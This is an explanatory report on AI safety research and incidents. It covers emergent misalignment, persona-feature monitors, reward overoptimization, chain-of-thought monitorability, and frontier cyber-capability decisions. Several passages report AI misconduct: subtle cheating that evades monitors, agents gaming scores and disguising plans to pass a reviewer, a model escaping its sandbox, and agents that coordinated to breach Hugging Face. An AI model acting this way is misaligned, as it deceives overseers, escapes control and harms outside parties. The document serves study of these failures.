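Emergent misalignment is an unplanned trait that researchers have detected, measured and partly reversed. It appears when fine-tuning a model on bad answers to a narrow task, such as insecure code, leads it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Although it is a propensity rather than a skill, researchers have tested the whole cycle of reading, judgement and intervention more thoroughly on it than on any other unplanned property.

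### A narrow task with broad effects

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments first released in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The requests did not mention security, and the answers did not point out the flaws.

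The model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks, as expected. But it also praised Nazi ideology, wrote that AI should enslave humans, and suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. On eight test questions, another model rated 20% of its answers misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models such as GPT-3.5. When the researchers asked for answers as Python code, the rate rose even in models that had seemed unaffected.

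Three control experiments helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. In the third control, the models were trained on the same insecure code, but the users gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching a class. These models also seemed normal, so Betley and colleagues suggested that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than the flaws themselves. The third control now looks weaker, because Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code requested for legitimate reasons gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions used classroom wording similar to that in the training data.

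Betley and colleagues say that the original result surprised even researchers in the field. Emergent misalignment may be predictable with hindsight. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could be used to predict how its alignment scores would vary afterwards. But they already knew which training to worry about and which questions to ask.

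It is also unclear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and finds it mainly in models with more than 200 billion weights. But Nghiem, Ho and colleagues produced it in all four of their models, which had 7 to 9 billion weights, by finetuning them on risky financial advice and subtle misinformation (*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, 2026). Differences in training data and in the definition of "consistent" may account for much of the disagreement.

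### Looking for the cause inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. The researchers, from OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 2.1 million features, and then searched these in four steps:

1. They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 test prompts and selected the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.
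2. They steered the original model with each feature and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
3. They steered misaligned models away from these features and checked that misalignment fell.
4. They read the texts that activated each feature most strongly.

The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad answers to coding questions more likely, but that character also gives bad answers to other questions.

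Later work supports parts of this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models. Steering a normal model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models the other way returned them almost to normal. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) shows that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the finished model. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for a stable internal signature of emergent misalignment.

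### Whether the features gave a warning

The toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined from every aligned one. It was also more sensitive than their behaviour test. When they trained models on mixtures of good and bad answers, the feature's activity rose substantially with only 5% bad answers, but misaligned answers appeared only once the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. In another experiment, a model trained to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% for misalignment, but the feature was more active in it than in a model that had not learned to cheat. Further tests showed that the cheating model was also more deceptive.

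This is good evidence that the feature was more sensitive than the 44 prompts. It does not show that the feature would give early warning during training, because the mixtures produced separate models rather than successive stages of one model.

The signal at 5% may have reflected a real change that the ordinary test questions missed. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture with 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers when asked to format them as Python strings. However, the two groups trained different models.

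Nghiem and colleagues tested the timing directly by taking a reading every ten training steps. In 24 runs that became misaligned, their monitor detected the misalignment before the behaviour test in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. The monitor can therefore replace frequent behaviour tests using fewer resources, but it rarely gives an early warning.

### Turning activations into a judgement

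A supervisor who already knows which trait to watch can use a persona vector, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a written description of the trait and computes the vector from average activations, as in ordinary steering. Researchers have since tested these vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

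The vectors can also help find the training examples responsible for a trait. *Concept Influence* (2026) compares several ways of filtering data that causes emergent misalignment. In two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, filtering with trait vectors reduced sycophancy more than filtering with influence functions, an established way to trace behaviour back to training examples. Developers can use such methods to filter data before training.

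For monitoring during training, Nghiem and colleagues used seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, sycophancy and confidence. At each checkpoint, they measured how far the model's average activations on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each direction. A second program, calibrated on earlier training runs, converted the seven numbers into a predicted misalignment rate. They called a checkpoint dangerous if its actual rate was above 6%, and compared several readings on training data the monitors had not seen:

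| Reading | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Nearly half of the checkpoints in this comparison were dangerous. If only 1 in 100 were dangerous, about a third of the seven-trait monitor's alarms would be real, compared with about 4% of the persona vector's.

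The error rates also depend on the set-up. When Nghiem and colleagues applied their best monitor unchanged to a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. After they recalibrated it on that model, it missed 16%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and recalibration did not fix this. It also needed enough examples of dangerous training, and missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints when those examples included no harmful-advice data and no reckless answers about extreme sports.

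The 6% limit applies to a debatable measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the test prompts, and may count a loss of ability as a change in character. It measures eight behaviours separately and finds that a low overall rate can hide a large shift in one of them. In the study by Nghiem and colleagues, a second judge model gave the same verdict on all 36 training runs, but both judges read answers to the same test prompts.

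### Reversing the change with more training

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. Some behaviours on a broader test did not fully return to normal within 180 steps, and the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the model trained on secure code.

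Other attempts were less successful:

- In an agent that processes images as well as text, further training on harmless examples cut the average misalignment score from 71 to 41, according to *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026).
- Steering a misaligned Llama model with 70 billion weights towards honesty, without retraining it, reduced misaligned answers from 41% to between 21% and 24%, as *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports.

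*An Emergent Mirage* reports that the models' recovery, which at first seemed almost immediate, depended largely on a difference in answer length between the training sets. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A supervisor who retrains a model therefore can't assume that it will resist the next batch of bad data.

A misaligned model can seem fully recovered on the usual questions and still give misaligned answers under a different prompt. Dubiński and colleagues took misaligned GPT-4o models and trained them on 10,000 harmless conversations, after which the models passed the standard test. When a system prompt asked for answers in a code template, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, at 0.41%. That is still rare, but the original GPT-4o gave none.

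The problem was far worse when the good and bad examples were mixed in one training set. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of the time with the code template. Developers could easily train on such a mixture by accident.

### Preventing the change during training

Preventive steering tries to stop a trait from forming. The researchers add the persona vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Although the vector makes the model more evil or sycophantic during training, it also makes the bad answers in the training data more likely, so the weights need to shift less toward the trait to fit them.

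Chen and colleagues recommended the method because it preserved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, point out that checks of this recommendation had measured only capability. They applied sycophancy and hallucination vectors to three models and found that this changed the models' refusals, by an amount that depended on the trait. The method may reduce general ability only slightly, but a supervisor also has to check other safety behaviour.

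Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise the model during fine-tuning if it strengthens features that cause misalignment. They add a term to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a feature's activity in the model during training, z₀ is its activity in the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum covers the selected features, with the sign reversed for those that misalignment weakens.

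The researchers found 20 such features in a Llama model trained to give bad financial advice, then used them while training on six kinds of bad advice or insecure code. They wanted the model to learn the bad task without becoming malicious elsewhere, which is harder than keeping it safe while it learns a good one. On average, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, but incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the intended task fell by about 4%. The method balanced safety and task performance better than preventive steering did.

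A simpler option is to stop training early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that this avoided emergent misalignment in most cases and kept more than 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues had doubted that it would work, because their models kept improving at the task after misalignment began. Both can be right, since stopping early gives up some of that improvement.

### How far the success extends to capabilities

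Of the four tests for an engineering object, emergent misalignment best meets the test of repeatability. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor has a known error as long as the model and training method are close to those used to calibrate it. Coverage is much weaker, because a change in format can expose behaviour that the usual questions miss. Interventions mostly work in the expected direction, but the size of the effect varies widely and preventive steering can alter refusals.

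Lowering a model's propensity to give bad answers helps because fewer users receive them. The same reduction would matter much less for a dangerous capability, because an attacker can keep asking or find an input that works as the code template did.

The researchers also knew what they were looking for. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone had already discovered the behaviour, that a model could easily grade it, and that suitable test prompts existed. When they repeated the first step of their search using only the training data, the toxic persona was still among the 100 features that had changed most, but someone would have had to recognise its importance. Recognising the relevant feature would be harder for a skill such as finding software flaws, because a feature that responds to insecure code may be active whether or not the model can exploit that code.

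In most of these experiments, training did not reward the model for changing the monitor's reading. *BLOCK-EM* is the exception. It is also the closest to a continuous loop, because its penalty responds to the features at every training step. It worked well for one pass through the data, but when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty on the original 20 features. They found new features in the same layer that could also produce misalignment, and blocking both sets kept it lower. This could happen without the model recognising the monitor, because training favoured any internal route to the bad answers that the penalty did not cover.

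## What happens when a monitor's reading becomes a training target

A model can stop triggering a monitor and still misbehave. In the *BLOCK-EM* experiments, misalignment returned through features that the penalty did not cover. Training makes outputs that earn a higher reward more likely, regardless of why they earn it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

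The same can happen when a monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward. Suppose a model gains 1 point for passing a programming test and loses 1 point if a monitor reports it for cheating:

| Behaviour | Passes the test | Reported by the monitor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Obvious cheating | 100% | 90% | 0.1 |
| Subtle cheating | 100% | 20% | 0.8 |

If the model starts out cheating obviously, training will push it towards subtle cheating. The monitor then reports cheating in 20% of tests, down from 90%, although the model cheats as much as before. Honest work earns the most only if the monitor catches more than 60% of subtle cheating, the penalty rises above 3 points, or the model gets good enough to pass more than 80% of tests honestly. But no penalty discourages a form of cheating that the monitor never reports.

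### How far quality follows the score

To find out when a reading stops being valid, researchers need to compare it with the truth as training goes on. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this for reward models, which score answers as people would. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to imitate its scores. They then selected answers that a proxy scored highly, or trained a model to produce such answers, and checked how the large reward model scored them.

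The simplest method is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from the model's usual ones by a distance

d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

which is the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence. It grows slowly, from 1.2 for 10 answers to 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. The true quality of the chosen answer, compared with an average one, followed the curve

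R = d(α − βd)

Here α is the rate at which quality first rises, and β sets how quickly the proxy's mistakes cancel the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality peaks at d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. The proxy's score keeps rising, so someone who looked only at that score would see steady improvement.

These values are illustrative and describe a very good proxy. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers. If β were 0.25, quality would peak at d = 2, after only about 150 answers.

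Gao and colleagues chose the formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both gave better results. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by the same formula with log d in place of the second d. The log d version also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a judge with 70 billion weights and a new formula that includes the amount of preference data the proxy learned from. The new formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

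Noise in the proxy explains only part of the curve. Picking the highest-scoring answer partly means picking one whose score is too high by chance. If errors vary as much as true quality does, about half of the apparent gain is real. Noise of this simple kind therefore reduces the gain but can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They did not expect their models to be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that the formula may fail for models that can.

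So the damage from optimising a flawed reading can be gradual and predictable, which is less bad than Goodhart's law suggests. But Gao and colleagues could locate the peak only because they had the large model to check against. A supervisor who wants to stop training at the peak needs another measurement of the same behaviour, one that training has not optimised.

### Why the chain of thought is informative

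A chain of thought is useful to a supervisor partly because developers usually don't reward it. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually rewards the final answer, and changes the reasoning only where that helps the answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the reasoning may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat.

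Their second reason comes from the design of the transformer. Information can pass from its later layers back to its earlier ones only through the tokens it writes, so a long enough series of reasoning steps has to go through the text. On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning without needing to, but training can change that tendency. Even on hard tasks, the text may leave out the part a supervisor most wants to see.

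In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to monitor another model's reasoning on programming tasks. This monitor was much better at detecting cheating than one that saw only the model's actions. They then added the monitor's verdict to the reward. A little of this training made the model behave better, but after too much, it still cheated at a significant rate and its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. The monitor's reading was least reliable when it looked best, the same pattern as in Gao and colleagues' curve.

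The obvious remedy is to leave the chain of thought out of the reward, but Korbak and colleagues explain why this is difficult. If people see the reasoning when they rate answers, they may give higher ratings when the reasoning looks nice. Training the answers to look good can also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. And if developers use a monitor to find and repair training tasks that allow cheating, over many training runs they may favour models whose cheating the monitor misses, even though no single run rewards this.

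Korbak and colleagues do not propose banning training on the reasoning directly. They think the safety gained from such training could plausibly outweigh the loss in monitoring for some models. They ask developers to measure how informative the reasoning is, publish the results and use them in decisions, for example by returning to an earlier checkpoint if the reasoning has become less informative.

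### Two companies' accidents

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have trained on chains of thought by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function in training Claude Mythos. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed. At OpenAI, automated graders received the reasoning in part of the training of several models, and the company discovered this when it built a system to search for such cases.

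In OpenAI's investigation, a model's reasoning seems to have stayed informative to a monitor even though a grader had accidentally seen it during training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader handled 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the grader's scores. OpenAI's measure of how much a monitor can learn from the reasoning also stayed roughly constant. The company repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and got the same result.

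Redwood's reviewer found this fairly convincing and said it removed about 80% of the concern that the error had raised. The remaining concern is that the training may have suppressed remarks too rare to affect OpenAI's measure. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or about one in 67,000 attempts overall, and the grader marked it down each time, the model might still learn to leave such remarks out. OpenAI's measure would not change, because the rest of the reasoning would be as informative as before. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed concerning remarks of this sort at perhaps 3%. But these companies do so much reinforcement learning that even a tiny share of it may exceed the amount in almost any published experiment on the subject.

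### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. In its tests, introduced in 2025, a monitor reads a record of what a model did and answers a question with a known answer, such as whether a hint affected the model's choice. The score combines the share of positive cases that the monitor detects and the share of negative cases that it clears. If we multiply the two, a monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

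The first results were encouraging. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then used did not seem to harm monitorability much. A developer could improve monitorability by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, though this would cost more to run. OpenAI has since released much of the test suite so that other companies can report comparable results. The 2025 paper *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* offers a cheaper check, in which a language model rates how readable the reasoning is and how much of the necessary reasoning it covers.

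OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) then reported a substantial decline. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning did worse than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. A monitor that saw the full record also generally did worse, while one that saw only the actions did better. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes almost empty. When Astra reasoned at length, the gap mostly closed, but it remained in two of the tests.

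Astra is also much better than GPT-5.5 Thinking and Sol at controlling what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI tests this ability because a model that can reshape its reasoning when it knows someone is monitoring it may appear safer than it is. The test asks a model to follow an arbitrary rule in its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The test measures a capability, so it does not show that Astra disguises its reasoning when nobody asks it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside unrelated text.

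OpenAI is "fairly confident" that training involved no significant direct grading of the reasoning. It found that the model's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, as did its ability to do tasks without any written reasoning. If that is right, keeping a monitor's reading out of the reward is not enough to preserve it. As models improve, fewer tasks force them to write their reasoning down, which removes one of Korbak and colleagues' two grounds for trusting it.

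A change in design could remove it faster. Astra uses a looped transformer, which can pass activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. OpenAI is quite confident that this design did not cause the rise in control. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

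The decline also makes other results harder to interpret, because a fall in alarms is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the monitor has become less sensitive. In a simulation of 54,218 programming tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. If the monitor had caught 80% of Sol's serious actions but only 40% of Astra's, the two models would have behaved about equally badly. That probably didn't happen, because OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions are usually visible without the reasoning, and Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's.

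OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate that a model is safe. As one alternative, it is studying monitors that read activations. Activations have the same weakness if training starts to depend on them, as in the *BLOCK-EM* experiments.

### Automated researchers and a test they never see

A project at Anthropic provides the best evidence that developers can optimise against readings without ruining them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train away ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and received a score.

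A system that tries hundreds of methods and keeps the best is an extreme case of optimising a reading, so the researchers built in several safeguards:

- The score combined three to five benchmarks that tested the same misbehaviour in different ways. It was a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero.
- The agents never saw the test questions. They handed over a trained model, and a separate program scored it.
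- A method failed if it clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.
- A second model read the code for every method before it ran, and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.
- One further benchmark for each misbehaviour stayed out of the process. The agents' instructions never mentioned it, and the operating system kept its data out of their reach.

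For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the benchmark that the agents had not seen. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. These conversations are a cleaner test than the hidden benchmark because the researchers had used that benchmark, but not the conversations, to help choose among the leading methods.

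The variety of benchmarks seems to have been essential. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. We would expect this failure from Gao and colleagues' curve, and it happened even though the agents had no access to the test questions.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its task, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. But the count comes from another monitor, and the researchers acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

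The mitigation was also partial. In side experiments on sycophancy, the standard set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap. We do not know whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The larger limitation is that all ten problems already had good benchmarks. If nobody has described an unplanned trait, there is no benchmark for the agents to optimise or for the supervisor to hold back.

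### What keeps a reading valid

Chen and colleagues kept a reading hidden from the agents, but a supervisor can make even a hidden test less informative by acting on its results. Suppose an audit misses a problem 10% of the time, and the developer retrains the model after every failed audit. If 20 successive versions still have the problem, and the audit's errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 88%. Although no reward depended on the audit, choosing the version that passed has the same effect as best-of-n selection. A hidden test therefore stays informative only if the developer uses it rarely, counts the attempts and keeps another test for the version that finally passes.

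Developers can also update a reading that they train on. Gao and colleagues calculated that if reinforcement learning covered the same total distance d in k rounds instead of one, with the proxy retrained on fresh judgements before each round, quality would be higher by β·d·log k. With β = 0.1, d = 5 and four rounds, the gain is about 0.7. The calculation assumes that each new proxy is as good as the first, and the method requires a source of judgements that the model has not learned to mislead. Retraining the proxy also does not reduce errors due to plain noise.

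How far a model can be trained on a monitor's reading before the reading becomes unreliable depends on whether behaving well is the easiest way to improve it. It probably was for Chen and colleagues' small models, because one change in behaviour improved the results of several dissimilar tests, while fooling the tests would have needed a separate trick for each. This is less likely for a model that can recognise tests and control its own reasoning, because it could improve every reading by behaving well only when a test seems likely. More tests of the same kind would not help against that strategy, but a different kind of measurement might, such as checking the model's behaviour after removing the recognition of a test from its activations, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

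A developer who trains a model to score badly on tests of a dangerous capability, such as hacking, may only teach it to hide the skill. Fine-tuning the model on a few correct answers can check for this, so it is a good test to keep out of training. If the developer also trains the model to resist that fine-tuning, they will need another test to find out whether the skill is gone.

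## Evidence from deployed systems and incidents

When a company finds a dangerous skill in a finished model, it usually leaves the skill in place and restricts who can use it. Some companies have written rules in advance that define levels of capability and the safeguards they must have before releasing a model at each level. The result is a slow control loop in which companies test a model's capabilities and adjust the safeguards to match.

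### OpenAI's levels for hacking

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two upper levels of cybersecurity capability. A model is "High" if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a general goal.

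OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level and said that OpenAI would at first restrict the model's most advanced hacking skills to a small group of testers.

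In August, OpenAI tightened its controls 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion. This was the right way to respond to an uncertain result, because a company that waits for proof will often act late.

The evidence for that conclusion was mixed in quality. Astra scored 100% on one benchmark of known flaws, so the benchmark couldn't measure how far its ability exceeded the test. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. With so few flaws, a model with a true success rate of 60% could easily score anywhere between 40% and 80%. The expert assessments were more convincing. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. However, the definition of Critical requires success against "many" systems, and people at OpenAI had to decide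 whether these were enough.

The safeguards do not remove the skill. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra's refusals. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers that read the conversation, monitors risky accounts more closely, and limits access.

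### Who decides

OpenAI wrote the levels, ran most of the tests, judged the results and chose the safeguards. Under the 2025 version of its framework, an internal safety group advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. Government agencies and outside safety organisations may test a model, but the framework gives them no veto.

Anthropic has similar levels for chemical and biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, it judged that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic's February rewrite of its policy dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

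One argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But a level that no longer requires any particular action is only a measurement, and someone still has to decide how to respond to it when the company has the most to lose by stopping.

Companies sometimes pause training without a rule requiring it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place.

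### Two models held back

The best-documented case of a complete loop involves a model that OpenAI trained to work alone for very long periods. When some staff used it internally, it misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not caught. In one case, they told it to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but the task instructions called for a public post. So the model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, the sealed computing environment it ran in, and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that step.

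*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the model, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and changed the monitoring. The old controls approved or blocked one action at a time, which misses cases where every step is acceptable but the sequence is not. For example, an agent may have permission to read customer files, compress files and upload files to a public site, but it should not do all three in a row. The new monitor checks the whole sequence of actions, and can pause the session and alert the user.

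To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This is evidence that the loop can work, although OpenAI had designed the safeguards around the same failures it used to test them. Any kind of misbehaviour that the monitor overlooks would also be missing from the later reports.

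In September, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Its predecessor had never gone beyond its target in the test that OpenAI built from the Hugging Face attack, so a good result for one model did not carry over to the next. The reported result for a single model can also change. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on that kind of test at 56%, but at 48% in its launch announcement for Astra, perhaps because the test had changed.

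### How a control loop fails

Engineers in safety-critical industries use a method called STPA to work out how a control loop can fail. It is based on STAMP, a model in which accidents happen because a system leaves the bounds that someone was supposed to keep it within. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI. An analyst lists the losses to prevent and the states that could lead to them, draws the control loop, and then examines how each part of it could contribute to those losses.

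The office thermostat can fail in several ways. Its thermometer may hang next to a radiator, which is a fault in the reading. It may be set up for a room with closed windows when someone has opened them, which is a fault in the supervisor's model of the system. The heater may be too weak, which is a fault in the intervention. Or every part may work, but the heat may come an hour too late.

Barrett and colleagues stress that harm can occur even when every component behaves as intended. Older methods that look for a broken part can miss such harm. Their analysis covers a simple loop and leaves systems with many AI agents to later work, but the largest incident of 2026 involved hundreds of agents.

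### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to find out whether agents can exploit software flaws. It ran the test in sandboxes, with some safeguards off to measure the most the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they shared a service for installing software packages.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents in training began leaving each other notes in that service in May. By late May some had used it to reach the internet, and an internal team had observed both behaviours. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several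 warnings. In the terms of the hazard analysis, the supervisor had a correct reading but a wrong model, because staff did not see what the agents' cooperation could lead to.

The next intervention closed particular openings but did not change the agents' tendency to look for them. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. Responders took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the known flaws. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board. Some of these agents had also trained during the weeks when the first board existed, so deleting that board did not remove what they had learned from it.

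Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI received an alert about its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and stopped the tests. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the responsible family of models by 23 July, but later found another version still in use and stopped it on 29 July.

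*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. The tests had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board. But of the 533 that were active on it as the attack accelerated, over 90% quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused.

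Tests of one agent at a time would have been a poor guide to what the group could do. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. The main model involved was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, below Critical. Yet OpenAI concluded that the agents had successfully attacked hardened production systems without human direction, which is close to its definition of Critical. A rating for one model can therefore understate what many copies of it can do together.

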